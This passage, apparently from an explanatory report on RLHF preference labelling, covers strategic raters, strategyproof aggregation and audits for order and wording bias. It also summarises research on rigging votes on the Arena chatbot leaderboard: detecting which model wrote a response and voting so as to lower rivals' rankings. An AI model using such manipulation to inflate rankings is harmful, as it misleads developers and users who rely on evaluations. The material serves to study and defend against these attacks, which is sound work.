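The clearest improvements are in tasks with correct answers, where researchers can measure accuracy. They suggest that payment can make people work harder, but they don't show that it would make comparisons of chatbot responses more honest. A developer could test Chen and colleagues' rule by paying half of a group of raters under it and the other half a flat fee, using pairs in which the longer response is better exactly half the time. Raters paid under the rule should choose the better response more often than the flat-fee group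 if the rule encourages careful reading, and the longer response more often if it encourages them to coordinate on length.

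## What happens when raters want to steer the model?

Payment rules are designed for raters who want money, but some raters may care more about how the finished chatbot behaves. Someone who finds chatbots preachy might mark every cautious response as worse, even when they think it is better.

Suppose three raters each say how warm a chatbot should be. Their ideal settings are 2, 5 and 9, and each prefers settings closer to their own ideal. If the developer uses the mean, honest answers produce a setting of 5.3. The rater who wants 9 can get it by reporting 20, because 2, 5 and 20 average 9. The rater who wants 2 could then report −19, which brings the mean down to 2. A scale from 0 to 10 limits how far a rater can move the mean, since reporting 10 instead of 9 only raises it to 5.7.

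If the developer uses the median, the result is 5 whether the rater who wants 9 reports 9 or 20. That rater can only move the median by reporting less than 5, which makes the chatbot colder. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting.

### Exaggerating with pairwise labels

Raters who choose between two responses can't report an extreme score like 20, but they can choose one kind of response more consistently than their real opinion warrants. Suppose ten raters would each honestly choose one kind of response 73% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 1. If one of them always chooses it, the overall share rises to 75.7% and the gap to 1.14.

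Raters can achieve more by lying about other pairs. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to pooled labels works like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by how many rivals each voter ranks below them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this can give raters a reason to misreport.

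For example, suppose three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five think C is the worst. Each rater compares every pair. A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so A gets the higher score. The two who prefer B can reverse this by lying only about A and C, a pair on which all five agree. If they choose C over A, A's share falls to 60% and B gets the higher score.

### The price of removing the incentive to lie

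*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses raters who want different things from the same model. A response's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, such as warmth and directness, and each rater has their own weights. Strategic raters label pairs of responses as if they had weights other than their own. The developer wants the model with the highest average value across raters.

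In a version of their example, Ines cares only about directness and Omar only about warmth. A balanced style scores 0.5 on both features, while a blunt style scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on warmth.

| | Balanced style | Blunt style |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Ines | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value to Omar | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if Ines pretends to dislike warmth | 0.50 | 0.75 |

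Ines gets the blunt style by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes directness. She gains 0.25 and Omar loses 0.50. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can also manipulate a method that protects the worst-off rater instead of maximising the average.

A single lying rater can provably destroy almost all the value a model could have had. However, the proof uses an example in which the honest raters' preferences are so weak that one person who claims the strongest possible preference outweighs all of them together.

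Removing the incentive to lie also limits how well a method can do. With k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most about 1/k of the possible value. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. If a voting rule can select any of three or more options and nobody can manipulate it, the rule must be a dictatorship, which always follows the same voter. A later version of the theorem covers rules that involve chance.

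Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite style, which they value at 1. They all value the same second choice at 0.99 and every other style at 0. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a dictatorship picks one rater's favourite, which is worth 1 in total.

This is a worst case, and following one rater loses much less value when people largely agree. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied random dictatorship, which can settle each question as a randomly drawn rater would. In theory its losses have no useful limit, because a majority with a weak preference can badly harm a minority with a strong one. But on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the possible value. A more practical worry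 is that if 5% of raters prefer a dangerous answer, the chatbot will give that answer 5% of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary training on pooled labels becomes strategyproof if raters make no errors and the training questions match those the chatbot will face. Each label is then a vote on one question, and the chatbot serves people as well as one that follows a randomly chosen rater each time. The two raters who falsely chose C over A would sometimes get C, which they like less than A, so they would have no reason to lie.

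This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Kleine Buening and colleagues studied methods that estimate how strongly each rater feels and then look for the best model overall, so raters can influence the outcome by exaggerating. Real raters also make errors, and developers usually push a chatbot towards the highest-scoring response instead of having it choose responses in proportion to the votes. With three or more possible responses, raters can then gain from lying about C again.

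### Taking the median of each weight

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k limit by assuming that a developer can adjust every feature independently. Their method uses each rater's labels to estimate that rater's weights, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

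If features are independent, the best model maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Apart from estimation error, only the sign of the median weight matters, so raters effectively settle each feature by majority vote and gain nothing by exaggerating. Ines had a reason to lie because more directness came with less warmth. If the developer could adjust the two separately, Ines could have all the directness she wanted without opposing warmth.

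Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. The most a rater can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs each rater labels, so four times as many labels halve it. The pairs must also vary enough in every feature. Leaving out constants and how well the pairs cover the features, the proven limit on how far the model falls short of the best one is

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

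where d is the number of features. Hiring more raters shrinks the first part but increases the second. To keep the second part constant while going from 10 raters to 100, the developer would need 100 times as many labels from each.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the model approaches the best one as the number of raters and labels increases. But they assume in their proof that the median of many raters' weights approaches the mean, which is false when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give warmth a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4, perhaps because they find it patronising. The mean is −1, so a cold chatbot has the highest average value. The median is 1, so the method makes the chatbot as warm as possible, and hiring more raters doesn't help. The conclusion holds if the median and the mean have the same sign for every feature.

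### Charging for influence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, keep the goal of maximising total value but charge participants for their effect on others. In their setting, several groups, such as hospitals in one city, share the cost of fine-tuning a model. Each group reports its size and a reward model of its preferences. Without charges, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for example by understating the value of the response it likes least.

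The charges extend a classic method named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves (VCG). Each group pays the difference between the value everyone else would have had without it and the value they have with it. The full formula also includes the usual penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point. Ignoring that penalty and treating value as money, Ines would face these charges:

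| | Ines is honest | Ines pretends to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Style chosen | Balanced | Blunt |
| Value to Ines | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Omar's value without Ines | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Omar's value with Ines | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ines's charge | 0 | 0.50 |
| Value to Ines after the charge | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Ines now does best by being honest. When both are honest, Omar pays 0.25 because his preference for warmth prevents Ines from getting the blunt style.

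Sun and colleagues prove that each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and that no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. For common versions of the penalty, any other charges that make honesty best can differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. They also ran simulations with the language model Llama 2, in which one group valued harmlessness and the other humour. A group gained from exaggerating its size or its preferences only when there were no charges. The simulations tested only these two kinds of lie and involved no real participants.

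Exact charges require an extra training run for each group, which might be acceptable for three hospitals but not for 40 raters. Sun and colleagues suggest shortcuts, such as stopping the extra runs early, but each weakens one of the guarantees.

Charging hired raters is harder still, because they expect wages. A developer could deduct the charges from their pay, but the raters whose labels changed the model most would then tend to earn least. The developer would also need to know how much money the model's behaviour is worth to each rater. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) addresses part of this problem by working from preference feedback instead of complete statements of people's costs. But measuring preferences in money would still give richer people more influence, which defeats the purpose if raters are meant to represent the public.

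*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* proposes using influence as the reward for honesty. It adjusts how much each rater's labels count over time, so that honest raters have more influence in the long run.

### Who could steer a model in practice?

A single hired rater has little power to steer the model. Suppose 40 raters, about as many as InstructGPT had, label equal numbers of pairs and their votes split evenly on some issue. If one of them always votes for the same side, that side's share of the votes rises to 51% and the reward gap to 0.05. If ten coordinate to vote that way, the share rises to 62.5% and the gap to 0.51.

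*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters may be strategic or ideologically motivated. No published case from 2025 or 2026 seems to show hired raters steering a model on purpose, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because such raters would be hard to catch. They could answer golden questions honestly and lie only on contested pairs, where their labels would look like a sincere minority view.

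Public voting sites are easier targets. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous responses. The site ranks chatbots from these votes using the Bradley-Terry model. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* says that every vote has shaped AI development. People can also make money by betting on the ranking. Struct's *will xai have the best ai model at the end of november* lists a market on Arena's top place in November 2025, with $514,000 in trading.

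Researchers have estimated how many votes an attacker would need to raise a chatbot's leaderboard ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple word-counting software could usually tell whether a response came from a particular chatbot, and was over 95% accurate on the best prompts. In a simulation, raising the fifth-placed chatbot to first took about 3,100 votes. Casting them took 206,000 prompts, because the attacker had to wait for that chatbot to appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found a more efficient method that also uses votes on other chatbots and improved rankings with only hundreds of votes.

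Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, link this weakness to the Borda count. They added up to 10,000 simulated votes to about 100,000 real ones. One simple rule was to vote for the favoured chatbot whenever it appeared and otherwise for the weaker of the two, which lowers strong rivals' rankings. This rule raised some chatbots by up to 15 places. Choosing each vote by recalculating the ranking raised them by up to 20.

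An attacker can also raise a chatbot's ranking with honest votes, by choosing which prompts to vote on. Adding honest votes on Hungarian prompts moved one chatbot from 33rd place to 18th, because it did relatively well in that language. A developer who trains on users' own conversations could face the same problem, since users choose the prompts.

These attacks would be harder on Arena's main text ranking, which has over 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. Gaining two or three places took under 2,000 votes in their data, so it might take up to 100,000 on the main ranking. They didn't test any attack on the live site. The leader's margin can still be very narrow. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that removing 0.003% of votes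 could change Arena's top chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, that was two votes out of 57,477, and one version of GPT-4 replaced another at the top. This shows how close the two versions were and isn't evidence that anyone had manipulated the votes.

There is little evidence of real attacks. In early 2025 Arena's developers said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, and they were adding login requirements and more checks for bots. An anonymous internet user claimed to have won bets by casting automated votes on the site. The operators disputed that such an attack would work, and there is no public evidence to settle the matter. Elections provide a clearer precedent. Fleisig and colleagues cite Benjamin Reilly's research, which documented effective strategic voting in Kiribati, where some elections use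 the Borda count.

Organised groups could also influence an open consultation about how a chatbot should behave, and taking the median response would not prevent this. Suppose 800 people have ideal settings spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a campaign recruits another 200 who all want 10. The mean rises from 5 to 6, and the median from 5 to 6.25. None of the 200 has to lie, so a strategyproof rule gives no protection. Inviting a random sample of the public would make it much harder for a campaign to pack the consultation.

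## Which experimental controls carry over to a labelling pipeline?

Raters who aren't trying to steer a model can still bias it if they all answer the same slanted question. Experimenters look for such slants by varying the conditions under which people answer. A developer could do the same in a small audit before paying for the rest of a dataset.

### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose the labels are about safety. The developer picks 1,000 pairs in which one response is more cautious than the other and opinion is fairly evenly divided. Two raters label each pair, one answering "Which response is less harmful?" and the other "Which response is safer?" Software randomizes the order of the responses. Forty raters each label 50 pairs over two sessions. They switch wording between sessions, and half of them start with each wording.

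The developer then compares how often raters chose the cautious response under each wording. With 1,000 labels per wording and a share near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 6 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 4,400 labels per wording, and 2 points would take 9,800. In the experiment on offensive tweets, changing the layout moved the share of labels by up to 7 points, so this audit would probably catch an effect of that size. It would usually miss the 1.4-point effect of swapping two screens.

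This calculation treats labels as independent, but labels from the same rater tend to be correlated. If that correlation were 0.05 and each rater saw only one wording, 1,000 labels would carry as much information as 290 independent ones, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 12 points. Switching wordings avoids most of this loss because it compares each rater's labels under the two wordings. However, a rater may keep applying the first question's standard in the second session, which would hide part of the effect. The developer can check for this by analysing the first session alone, though this would detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

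### Order and wording in the reward model

The developer can also measure the effect of order by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + 0.2 × s)))

Here s is 1 if A appears first and −1 if it appears second. With a coefficient of 0.2, raters choose the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time (1/(1 + exp(−0.2))). Training estimates the coefficient along with the rewards, and the developer drops the term when using the reward model to score responses. With 2,000 labels on evenly matched pairs, the coefficient has a standard error of about 0.045, so a value of 0.2 would be easy to distinguish from zero.

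Even without the extra term, random order removes nearly all of this bias. Two equal responses each win 55% of the time when shown first and 45% when shown second, which averages to 50%. If one response is better by 1 point, it wins 77% of the time when shown first and 69% when shown second. This averages to 73%, from which a reward model that ignores order learns a gap of 0.99 points.

Random order cancels the order effect only if the effect is the same for every response. Suppose a long response gains 0.4 when it comes first, because raters tire and skim the other one, but loses nothing when it comes second. Random order then leaves an average bias of about 0.2 towards long responses. To detect it, the developer has to estimate the order effect separately for long and short responses.

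Order effects in real human labels seem to be smaller. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an NVIDIA dataset, reports a 5.1% difference in preference between positions, possibly because the response read last makes a stronger impression. If that difference means the second response won about 52.5% of the time, the coefficient is −0.1.

A dataset's average can also hide order effects. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's larger successor, raters compared responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The average over 40,476 pairs was close to balanced, at −0.003, but coding pairs averaged −0.128, more than six standard errors from zero, while general and multilingual pairs leaned slightly towards the second response. Wang and colleagues say that raters' habits could explain such leanings, but so could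 placing some models' responses first more often than others'. Showing each pair in both orders, to different raters, would separate these explanations.

Wording needs a different term because it favours a kind of response rather than a position. The developer can add

d × w × (c(A) − c(B))

to the reward gap, where w is 1 for "less harmful" and 0 for "safer", and c is 1 for a cautious response and 0 for a direct one. If raters choose the cautious response 56% of the time under the first wording and 50% under the second, d is 0.24.

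If every rater sees "less harmful", w is always 1, and two explanations fit the data equally well. Either raters prefer cautious responses by 0.24, or they have no preference and the question's wording produced the 0.24. The 95% confidence interval for the cautious share runs from 53% to 59% with 1,000 labels, and from 55.7% to 56.3% with 100,000. If the true share is 50%, the extra labels make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

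Using both wordings makes it possible to estimate d, but someone still has to choose between them. "Less harmful" may have prompted raters to think about harm, or "safer" may have failed to make them look for it. Mixing the wordings equally would give cautious responses an advantage of about 0.12, but this is a compromise and may not be the true value.

### Hidden repeats

The developer can show raters some pairs again to see whether their views are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that most widely used preference datasets don't allow this check, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. In the audit, raters could repeat 450 labels under the original wording and 450 under the alternative wording. If they give the same answer 80% of the time under the original wording and 72% under the alternative, the 8-point drop is due to wording, and the remaining disagreement is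 ordinary instability. The audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

The repeats can't identify individual bad raters. Each rater would have only about 11 repeats under the same wording, so a result of 80% would have a margin of error of roughly 24 points.

Raters may also remember a pair when they see it again in reverse order. For this reason, *FiRE* (2026), a paper on ranking machine translations, tested AI evaluators for order effects but not human ones. A labelling pipeline that repeats pairs should therefore hide the repeats among new pairs and wait several days before showing them. It can also measure order effects in people by showing the two orders to different raters.

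### Expectations, understanding and consequences

The developer could bound demand effects by telling one group of raters that it expects cautious responses to win more often, and another group that it expects the opposite. If raters respond like participants in the experiments with weak messages, the two groups would differ by about 6 points, and detecting that difference would take 1,000 labels per group. These labels would be unsuitable for training, and raters who discussed the study with each other would discover that they had been told opposite things.

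The method is also harder to interpret in a workplace, where a stated expectation sounds like an instruction. Months of guidelines and rejected labels may be stronger cues than a one-sentence message, and the bounds would then fail. Raters also know that they are training an AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which this knowledge led people to change their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the system a norm. The developer could measure this effect by telling only some raters what the labels are for, although withholding the purpose from the others raises questions of consent.

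Comprehension checks are a cheaper control. Developers can quiz raters on what to do when a warm response contains an error, or on whether "harmful" includes harm to people other than the user. Raters for the first HelpSteer project had to take a training course and pass preliminary assignments. Such checks catch misunderstandings, whereas golden questions mostly catch low effort. But a rater can pass a quiz and stop following the guidelines a week later. If raters are supposed to represent the public, teaching them the "right" meaning of harm may also remove the disagreement the developer wants to record.

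Giving raters' choices real consequences is the hardest control to transfer, and the closest substitute is still letting raters bid for access to a chatbot. Some of the most consequential pairs may never be labelled. HelpSteer3's guidelines told raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which would have excluded the question about doubling a dose of paracetamol.

The audit needs 4,900 labels in total for the two wordings, the repeats and the messages. HelpSteer3 collected at least three labels for each of its 40,476 pairs, or more than 121,000, so the audit would add about 4% more labels to a project of that size.

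| Control | What it detects | What it cannot detect | Cost in the audit | Tried on labels for AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | An average pull towards one position | Effects that depend on the response, or raters' opposite habits that cancel out, unless analysed separately | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Two wordings | A difference caused by the question | Which wording is right; a slant that both share | 1,000 extra labels, usable for training | Only in small studies, mostly on other tasks |
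| Repeated items | Unstable answers | A rater who consistently misreads the question | 900 labels | Rarely by design; PRISM contains some repeats |
| Opposite expectation messages | How far raters follow perceived wishes | The effect of cues stronger than the messages | 2,000 labels, unsuitable for training | Apparently not |
| Comprehension checks | Misunderstood instructions | Later carelessness; disagreement with the guidelines | A few minutes per rater | Yes |
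| Real consequences | Stated values that change when people must pay | Framing effects; the value of an answer to someone else | Chatbot access and spending money for each person | Promised in *PRISM-X* but not delivered |

Random order is worth using on every pair. Testing two wordings is the best use of extra money, because it can reveal a bias that more ordinary labelling would not. Testing the expectation messages costs as much and gives a less certain answer, so it is better suited to an occasional study than a routine check.

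### What changes outside the laboratory

A typical laboratory session lasts about an hour, while the five raters in CardinalPrefs made about 5,000 judgements each. Other projects collect fewer labels from each rater. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 raters, who averaged roughly 20 to 30 labels each on the pairs in the final dataset.

A rater who has labelled 3,000 pairs may have become a better judge or may have learned to pick whichever response has headings. The developer can't distinguish these possibilities by auditing only raters' first 50 labels, but could instead spread the audit pairs over the whole project and estimate the order and wording terms separately for early and late labels. Splitting the same 2,000 labels this way would raise the smallest detectable wording effect from 6 points for the full set to 9 points for each half.

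Guidelines also change during a project. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers use the first weeks to refine their goals and methods, and expect to discard more of the early data. Suppose a developer rewords the question in week three and the share of labels favouring the cautious response rises. The new wording may be responsible, but raters have also had more practice, and the responses may come from a newer model. To isolate the effect of the wording, the developer has to run both versions in the same weeks and assign raters to them at random.

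A vendor usually recruits and trains the raters, so the developer may not know what the raters have been told. In HelpSteer3, the vendor Scale AI managed the general, science and coding pairs, and its raters' verdicts clustered around "better". The vendor Translated managed the multilingual pairs, and its raters' verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. Sending the same few hundred English pairs to both vendors would help distinguish between these explanations.

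Cleaning data before an audit can hide the problems the audit should find. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs with large remaining disagreements. They report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and credit the filtering for part of it. If raters chose only between A and B, any five labels would include three that agree, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even from coin flips. HelpSteer3's finer scale reduces this inflation, but the score still can't show how much raters originally disagreed.

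An audit needs the unfiltered labels, with a code for each rater, the time of each label, and the order and wording shown to the rater. The developer should ask for these in the contract. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered the promised data only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that standard terms often prohibit customers from publishing the data.

### What developers disclose

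Outsiders can rarely tell which of these controls a company uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Twelve of these concern how companies acquire data, including what instructions they give data workers and how they pay them. IBM made all twelve disclosures, Anthropic three and OpenAI one, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI made none. On average, the companies made 31% of the twelve.

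That average is a poor measure of disclosure about labelling, because the twelve items also cover web crawling and licensed data. The individual reports are more informative. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, gives "Not disclosed" for the instructions to data workers, and OpenAI also scored zero for information about the workers' pay and conditions. None of the 100 items covers whether a company randomises the order of responses or repeats any pairs, so a company could get a perfect score without doing either.

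Companies have also become less willing to submit reports. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to do so in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. The average score fell from 58 to 41, probably partly because the researchers had made the criteria stricter.

Dataset builders disclose more. HelpSteer3's paper, for example, names its vendors, lists where raters live and includes the guidelines. It says that Translated's raters earn at least their local minimum wage and that Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and living costs, but it gives no rates. Under the guidelines, raters first scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and their comparison was supposed to match the difference between the scores. Preference-strength labels such as "much better" are therefore not independent of the helpfulness scores.

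Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams skip human labels and use AI feedback or existing reward models. The largest developers don't disclose their mix of human and AI labels, but Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data.

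AI labels still need experimental controls. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that an AI's agreement with human labels rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the response people preferred moved from first to second place, an order coefficient of about −0.14. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI models favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Order effects are easier to control in AI raters than in human ones, because a developer can show an AI the same pair in both orders without it remembering the first. The developer can vary the wording just as easily, but still has to decide which answer to trust when the answers differ.

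### Do the controls improve the trained model?

No published study seems to have trained chatbots with and without this set of controls. The closest evidence is the small experiment in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded a question about a driving game and learned better rewards from the answers.

HelpSteer3 offers a hint that labelling conditions matter. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English-language pairs, another on the multilingual pairs and a third on all the pairs.

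| Training data | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| English (general, science and coding) | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All pairs | 78.5% | 68.9% |

Combining the data gave worse results on both benchmarks than using either part alone. Lengthening the worse response also reduced the English reward model's accuracy more than the multilingual one's. On a set of short correct responses, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different vendors and guidelines could have caused this, but the languages, prompts and difficulty also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any control.

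Training with the English reward model raised a chatbot's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one, which was less swayed by length, raised it only to 69.8. A developer who tests a control only on reward-model benchmarks could therefore misjudge its value.

A direct test would use the same raters and pairs to train two reward models, one on labels from a single wording and one on labels from both, and compare how well they predict users' choices between answers to their own questions. If the two models disagreed on 10% of pairs and the better one was right in 55% of those cases, its overall accuracy would be 1 percentage point higher than the other's. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 7,800 user choices, more than the entire audit.
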